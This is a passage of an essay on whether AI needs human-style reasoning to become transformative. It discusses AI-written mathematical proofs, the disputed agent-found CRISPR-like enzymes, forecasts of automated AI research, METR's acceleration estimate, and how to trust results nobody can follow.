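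He says that a perfect mimic of human intelligence would satisfy him, whether or not it was conscious, so his objection isn't about what happens inside the machine either. If agents worked alongside researchers and the agents' new terms caught on, they would meet his standard without having to think like people.

A discovery from September 2026 falls between a closed problem and an open one. Anthropic said that about 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new system of enzymes resembling CRISPR, the bacterial defence that biologists adapted for editing genes. A computer can check that the genes are in the database and how closely they resemble known ones. Finding out what the enzymes do takes laboratory work, and their function was still unknown a month later.

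It is also unclear how much the agents did on their own. In CNN's *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (2026), Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, calls the discovery "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work that the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude. He did not allege deliberate copying, and thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested. Anthropic told The New York Times that it doesn't train Claude on users' transcripts and that its biology team can't read them. If the two groups did work independently, their agreement is good evidence that the enzyme system is real, but we would need a record of the prompts to know who had the idea of looking there.

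Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), raised a different objection in June 2026, arguing that supervised generative models can't make discoveries. In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he had said that language models learn to imitate people and have no goal or standard of truth to check themselves against. This is a serious problem for a model that only imitates, because even if it wrote something new and true, it would have no way to tell that it was true.

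The systems in this section can find out whether their proofs are correct, because Lean checks them. Developers also now train models by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, so the models no longer learn only by imitation. Evolution shows that a weak generator can produce complex results when paired with a good test. Mutations are mostly harmful and involve no foresight, but selection has built eyes and wings out of them. Sutton's argument is therefore strongest for problems whose answers can't be checked, which is also where current agents do worst.

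### Answers without explanations

Several mathematicians and philosophers make a more basic complaint that a checked proof may not help anyone understand. De Toffoli and Duede (2026), in *After Math*, distinguish a logical proof, which a machine can check, from an intelligible one, which shows people why the theorem is true and gives them ideas to use elsewhere. A huge logical proof used to be intelligible too, because nobody could write one without first grasping the main ideas. De Toffoli and Duede think OpenAI has given an answer to the Navier–Stokes problem but not yet a solution.

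Tao (2026) had warned of this five days before the announcement. Engineers already know how to simulate fluids well enough for practical purposes, so the problem was valuable largely for what people would learn by solving it. An AI-generated solution that nobody could learn from might spoil the problem for everyone else. Buckmaster called the first AI-written proof that Alpöge sent him "the most horrendous I have ever read".

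Explaining a discovery and seeing what else it makes possible are part of the intellectual work that human mathematicians do. A system that couldn't do this work would fall short of AGI, even if AGI is defined only by results and not by how a system thinks.

Current systems fall short more on some proofs than on others. Researchers learned from OpenAI's proof of a faster method for multiplying matrices much as they would have from a colleague's. Within weeks, Rafael Pass had found an independent proof and another group had extended the result to every number system in which division works. *Exposition of OpenAI's Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)* (Shpilka, 2026) explains the method for other researchers.

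The Riemann proof is taking longer to understand. Three days after its release, nobody could explain all of it, including Alpöge, who wrote that he had yet to master large parts. Michael Rubinstein used Claude, Codex and Gemini to help write a 265-page guide in the style of classical number theory, but the draft still relies on thirteen statements it doesn't prove. Alpöge expects mathematicians to simplify the argument a great deal. The 76,000-line version suggests AI can help them do it, though people may still not understand a shorter proof.

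## Forecasts and measured impact: does transformation depend on human-style reasoning?

Proving the Riemann hypothesis wouldn't make an economy grow faster, but AI could have transformative effects, on the scale of the industrial revolution, by two routes. Through direct automation, AI could take over enough existing tasks to have effects that large. Through automated AI research, it could take over the work of improving AI until the improved systems have whatever today's systems lack.

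### What each route needs

Direct automation can often make up for poor reasoning with experience, so a machine that learns slowly can still take over a task that comes up millions of times in similar forms. Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* compares a learner in Florida, who needs 50 hours of supervised driving to qualify for a licence, with Waymo's driverless cars, which have covered more than 200 million miles. At 30 miles an hour, 50 hours is 1,500 miles, so the cars have had over 130,000 times as much practice, not counting billions of miles in simulation. But each new car doesn't have to repeat that practice, because every car can run the same software.

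Unreliability also costs money. In November 2026 Google DeepMind released a test in which models answer simple everyday questions repeatedly. According to Techkoll's *Ingen av 18 AI-modeller svarade rätt varje gång i nytt Deepmind-test* (2026), the best models solved nearly every type of task at least once, but none of the 18 got everything right every time. If software can catch the errors, the model can try again. Otherwise a person has to check the answers, which may take most of the time the model saved.

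Poor reasoning could stop direct automation altogether where a task is unlike anything in the training data and nobody can quickly tell whether an answer is right, such as working out how a new disease spreads. How much this matters depends on how much of the work is like that. If AI does a share s of a job k times faster and leaves the rest alone, the whole job gets faster by a factor of

1 / ((1 − s) + s/k)

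Doing half of a job ten times faster makes the whole job only 1.8 times faster, and doing that half instantly would double the speed. If AI did 95% of the job instantly, the whole job would be 20 times faster. People can move from the automated part to the rest, but that doesn't help if the rest consists of waiting for cells to grow.

In automated AI research, many ideas can be scored, for example by how well a model predicts text after a fixed amount of training. A system with little insight could propose thousands of changes and keep the ones that raise the score, just as agents can find proofs by repeated attempts and checking. This is harder than in mathematics because each test uses expensive chips and chance can make a useless change look good. Progress would stop if the next advance needed an idea that raises no score until it is nearly complete. The agents in the shadow evaluations,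 which worked on questions about AI, gave up on problems that needed new ideas.

AI systems that don't reason as scientists are supposed to could also automate AI research and build a system that does. In that case, AGI might require human-style reasoning even though building it did not.

### The argument from sequential reasoning

Rafael Harth's *≤10-year Timelines Remain Unlikely Despite DeepSeek and o3*, from early 2025, divides human thought into a generator, which makes ideas pop into our heads, and an assessor, which we use when we mull an idea over and realise that it is worse than it seemed. Harth argues that AGI needs an assessor and that language models have only a generator, like a clever, well-read person who says the first thing that comes to mind.

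This matters for what Harth calls sequential reasoning, in which each step depends on the one before. For example, suppose you have to number seven cards in a circle so that four cards in a row each have two neighbours that match each other, and the other three don't. Using the same number everywhere fails, because then every card has matching neighbours. Alternating 0 and 1 is nearly right, and changing the last card to 2 gives 0-1-0-1-0-1-2, which works. Few people could see this answer at once, but many could find it by trying something and noticing what is wrong with it.

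In April 2023, GPT-4 guessed at this puzzle and got it wrong. The June version wrote out some steps but usually still got it wrong. By early 2025, DeepSeek's R1 could solve it by checking its conclusions and going back when they failed. Harth accepted that a generator can imitate an assessor in this way, but guessed that models could manage only about four dependent steps and expected them to gain steps one at a time. Research that takes a person ten years needs many steps, so Harth's best guess for AGI was more than ten years, perhaps 15.

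Harth also distinguished steps that are easy to check from steps that aren't, such as deciding which research problem deserves attention. The hardest steps involve inventing a new concept, such as "dietary fibre", which groups many different molecules together. A good concept replaces hundreds of steps with one, which lets people do research despite their limited patience for long arguments. Harth thought models were worse at steps that are hard to check than at those that are easy to check, and worse still at inventing concepts.

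Several readers thought progress would be much faster. One estimated that models could do mathematics tasks that take people about half an hour, and that this length was doubling every six months or less. At a doubling every six months, it would reach 64 hours in three and a half years. Harth replied that steady doubling was implausible, because the difficulty of an argument grows quickly with its length. Others asked why companies with billions of dollars to spend would need a decade to build an assessor once they knew they needed one. Harth thinks the brain has a lot of specialised machinery for assessment, while one critic thinks it has very little.

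On checkable steps, the evidence from 2026 goes against Harth. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) put the doubling time for the length of software tasks at 4 to 4.5 months. The Riemann proof also took far more than four steps, though Alpöge guided the work and Lean checked it. Harth had allowed for this, writing that if sequential reasoning turned out to be a single trick, models could go from four steps to 1,000 in two years.

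The claim about steps that can't be checked has held up much better, since specialists still find serious faults in agents' open-ended research. The evidence on new concepts is mixed. In May 2026, an AI system disproved an 80-year-old conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős. In *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* ("Can AI make an 'Einstein-style' scientific breakthrough?"), Zhang (2026) reports that Sendhil Mullainathan, a computer scientist at MIT, considers this real conceptual progress because the system introduced small new abstractions. But Mullainathan adds that the system still combined ideas already in the literature.

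Optimistic forecasts have also been wrong. In 2025 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published a scenario called AI 2027, in which AI overtakes people within a few years. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the pace they predicted. They later revised that figure to about 75%.

### The wrong kind of algorithm?

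Steven Byrnes, who studies the safety of brain-like AI, expects language models to level off before they become transformative. He thinks an AGI able to do original science will use a different kind of algorithm, though he says this with much less confidence than critics such as Marcus.

One reply is that even if language models are the wrong kind of algorithm, a very large one could be clumsy and wasteful yet just capable of developing a better design within a year or two. It could also make up for learning slowly by writing its own practice problems and training new versions of itself on them. This would cost far more than learning as people do, but a company might be able to afford it. The person who made this reply claimed only that nobody has a convincing argument that this won't happen. Byrnes's prediction is still open, because language models haven't levelled off and no other approach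 has overtaken them.

Some well-known researchers have left large AI companies to look for an alternative, and two of them have raised about a billion dollars each. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, wants machines to learn how the world works by watching it and acting in it. His design predicts a summary of what will happen next instead of every word or pixel, so it can ignore irrelevant detail. A robot using one version moved objects it had never seen. David Silver, who led reinforcement learning research at DeepMind, wants systems to learn entirely from their own trial and error, as AlphaZero did when it mastered chess without studying human games.

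Yuan Cao, another former DeepMind researcher, compares a language model to a net that always has holes, however densely you weave it. His company, Unreasonable Labs, combines language models with explicit concepts that the system can rearrange. The company says its system designed a strong, light and flexible sheet modelled on a butterfly's wing. When Transformer's writer and editor gave Claude Opus 4.8 the same problem, the model produced something similar, so the example doesn't show that the new approach was necessary.

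AGI may not need human-style reasoning even if these researchers are right about language models. Cao's explicit concepts come closest to such reasoning. Silver's system would learn nothing from people and might think less like us than a language model does. All three want better learning, which human-style reasoning can provide but other methods might too. Adam Marblestone, a neuroscientist who used to work at DeepMind, suggests that people may be better only at learning what matters in human life, not at learning in general. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, thinks there is about a 50% chance that AGI still needs one or two big ideas.

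### Time saved by scientists

If AI is going to transform science by direct automation, scientists should already notice some effects. *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026), a study by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech, surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain. The scientists reported saving nearly seven hours a week on average and putting most of that time back into research. Nearly half used AI every day.

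Seven hours is about a sixth of a 40-hour week, so the gain would be large if discoveries rose in proportion. But Hall reports in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* that 44% said their main bottleneck had moved to later stages of research, such as physical experiments. About 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about 25% said it had shrunk. Of those who saved time, 46% spent more than a quarter of that time checking the AI's output.

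These are scientists' own estimates, and people can misjudge how much time a tool saves them. The study also recruited the scientists through online panels, which may attract keen users of AI. Still, the pattern matches the formula for partial automation, which predicts that when desk work gets faster, laboratory work takes up a larger share of the time that remains.

Better reasoning would remove only part of that bottleneck. Mice would still take just as long to age, and James Zou of Stanford told Hall that automated laboratories can mostly do only some chemistry experiments. But a backlog also grows when it is easier to think of hypotheses than to judge which ones deserve a test. A system that could pick which three of a laboratory's 50 ideas to test would be more useful than one that suggested another 50. Agents lacked this kind of judgment in the shadow evaluations, so here the lack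 slows science down without stopping it.

Most scientists still seem to use AI as an assistant. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, studied more than half a million messages from 1,819 scientists on a ChatGPT plan for academics. Reading and writing made up over half of the average scientist's use. When developing a specific research question, scientists typically supplied the idea and asked the AI to refine or evaluate it.

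### AI that speeds up AI research

The best evidence on automated AI research comes from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. Its staff spent 11 weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, interviewing about 15 employees and studying internal data. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. They guessed, with substantial uncertainty, that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration.

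The estimate comes from Anthropic's version of an index that combines scores on many benchmarks. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), scores have risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval: 1.5 to 2.8). Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the figure ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. Much of the evidence also concerns tasks with clear answers. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the reasoning behind the 80%.

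If AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up the researchers by much more than that. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains why. Models improve because companies use more computing power and because researchers find better methods. If better methods normally supply a share m of progress, and AI speeds up only that part, doubling the total requires methods to improve faster by a factor of

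1 + 1/m

The required speed-up in discovering methods is threefold if methods supply half of the progress and 2.5-fold if they supply two thirds. Finding better methods takes both labour and experiments. In a simple economic model where the two matter equally and the number of experiments stays the same, tripling the rate of discovery takes nine times the labour. Ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. Allowing for this and for uncertainty about the speed-up, Cotra arrives at roughly a tenfold increase in what each researcher can do. Anthropic's staff informally estimate about twelvefold.

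If the increase is tenfold, the work that AI can't speed up took at most a tenth of researchers' time before AI. If AI never learned to do that work, the increase could never go beyond tenfold without more people. The forecast therefore depends on whether AI can take over this remaining work, which may well include the judgment that open-ended research needs.

The AI Futures Project's *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead et al., 2026) forecasts that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slow development. The term means an AI so good that a company would rather dismiss all its human researchers than give up the AI, even if it could replace those researchers with the best in the world. The update also gives a 35–65% chance that AI will surpass top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

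The METR report was their largest single reason. They took it to mean that AI was making progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. Three months earlier, even their most aggressive model had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November. So they tried several ways of projecting recent trends:

| Method | When it predicts a superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extending the recent growth in AI's research taste | July or September 2027 |
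| Extending how much AI speeds up staff, by their own reports | Mid-2028 |
| Extending the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI automates | Late 2027 |
| The group's full model, restricted to runs that match the METR estimate | February 2027 |

The methods agree fairly well, but they rely heavily on data about one company over one year, so an error in the METR estimate or in Anthropic's figures would affect several of them at once. Lifland and colleagues also say they published quickly and may have made modelling mistakes.

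Their model assumes that research taste grows as AI improves, and in its median run AI's taste matches a typical researcher's in September 2026. That is hard to reconcile with the shadow evaluations, although the agents in those evaluations used weaker models than Anthropic's best internal ones. If taste grows smoothly along with other abilities, human-style reasoning may emerge as a by-product of ordinary progress, or turn out not to matter. But progress will slow before AI becomes a superhuman researcher if taste needs a separate breakthrough.

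Still, one forecast from the optimistic side may have been too cautious. In 2025, one of Harth's critics gave a 25% chance that AI would accelerate AI research by a good margin, such as doubling it, by June 2027, and a 50% chance by January 2031. If METR is right, Anthropic had come close to that by October 2026.

### Could a machine have discovered general relativity?

Hassabis now expects AGI within two to three years, Kanchwala reports in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*. In February 2026 he proposed a demanding test for it: whether a system trained only on what people knew in 1911 can derive general relativity, the theory of gravity Einstein completed in 1915.

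Zahavy (2026) argues in *LLMs can't jump* that a language model could probably work out the consequences of Einstein's assumptions but would fail to come up with the assumptions themselves. Einstein had to come up with them when there were very few observations to suggest them. Zahavy calls this step abduction, the invention of a new explanation, and says that language models have no mechanism for it.

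Early attempts at similar tests have mostly failed. Michael Hla trained a model on text from before 1900 and gave it a description of the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal. One of its answers described light as breaking up into many independent pulses, which is close to the idea of a photon, but its output usually imitated the language of old physics books without showing an understanding of the problem. Nick Levine and colleagues built a model that was meant to contain no information from after 1930, but it could answer some questions about the 1950s because some of its training documents were misdated. Mullainathan's group trained a model on simulated planets that obeyed Newton's laws, and it produced a different, wrong law of gravity for each system.

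We can infer little about the best current models from these failures. Far less text survives from before 1911 than developers use to train a modern model, so a historical model is likely to be weaker at everything. Most people, including most physicists, would also fail the test. If AGI means matching a capable adult, a system could therefore fail the test and still be AGI, even though it couldn't yet do one of the rarest kinds of intellectual work.

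Passing would be much more informative, provided that no later knowledge had leaked in. It would refute Zahavy's claim and be much harder to dismiss as a search with a good checker. There was one check available in 1911, Mercury's orbit, which turns about 43 arcseconds a century more than Newton's theory predicts. But fitting that number isn't enough. In 1894 the astronomer Asaph Hall showed that gravity would produce the extra turn if its strength fell with distance to the power 2.00000016 instead of 2. Hall's formula fitted Mercury without explaining anything, and it later failed for the Moon.

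The test is also easier than it sounds. By 1911 Einstein had published the idea that gravity and acceleration are locally indistinguishable, and mathematicians had worked out the geometry he would need. A request for a new theory of gravity also gives the system its problem, which Einstein had to choose for himself. And the test measures only the result. A machine might pass by trying a million sets of equations and keeping the simplest set that agreed with everything known. That would be a great discovery, but it wouldn't show whether the machine had reasoned as Einstein did.

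### Trusting results that nobody can follow

When a colleague reports a surprising result, we can ask how they got it and look for the weak step. This works much less well with a machine, because its written reasoning may not describe what produced the answer. If we can't follow the process, we have to rely on checking the output. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) says the biggest question that AI agents raise for science funders and policymakers is how to validate the coming wave of AI-generated ideas.

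A good track record can replace some of the checking. If a system got one answer in 1,000 wrong, it would have about a 5% chance of getting 3,000 independent answers right in a row (0.999³⁰⁰⁰). So 3,000 checked answers without an error are good evidence that its error rate is below one in 1,000, however it works. Similarly, we trust many medicines because trials showed they worked before anyone knew why.

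But a track record only covers questions like the ones it came from, and building one requires knowing the right answers. Laboratories can measure protein structures, but it is much harder to establish what caused a recession or which research programme a country should fund for the next 20 years. No one has thousands of settled answers to questions like these, and a wrong answer may go unnoticed for decades. Someone deciding whether to accept a machine's advice on them would want to see its reasons and know that those reasons actually led to the advice.
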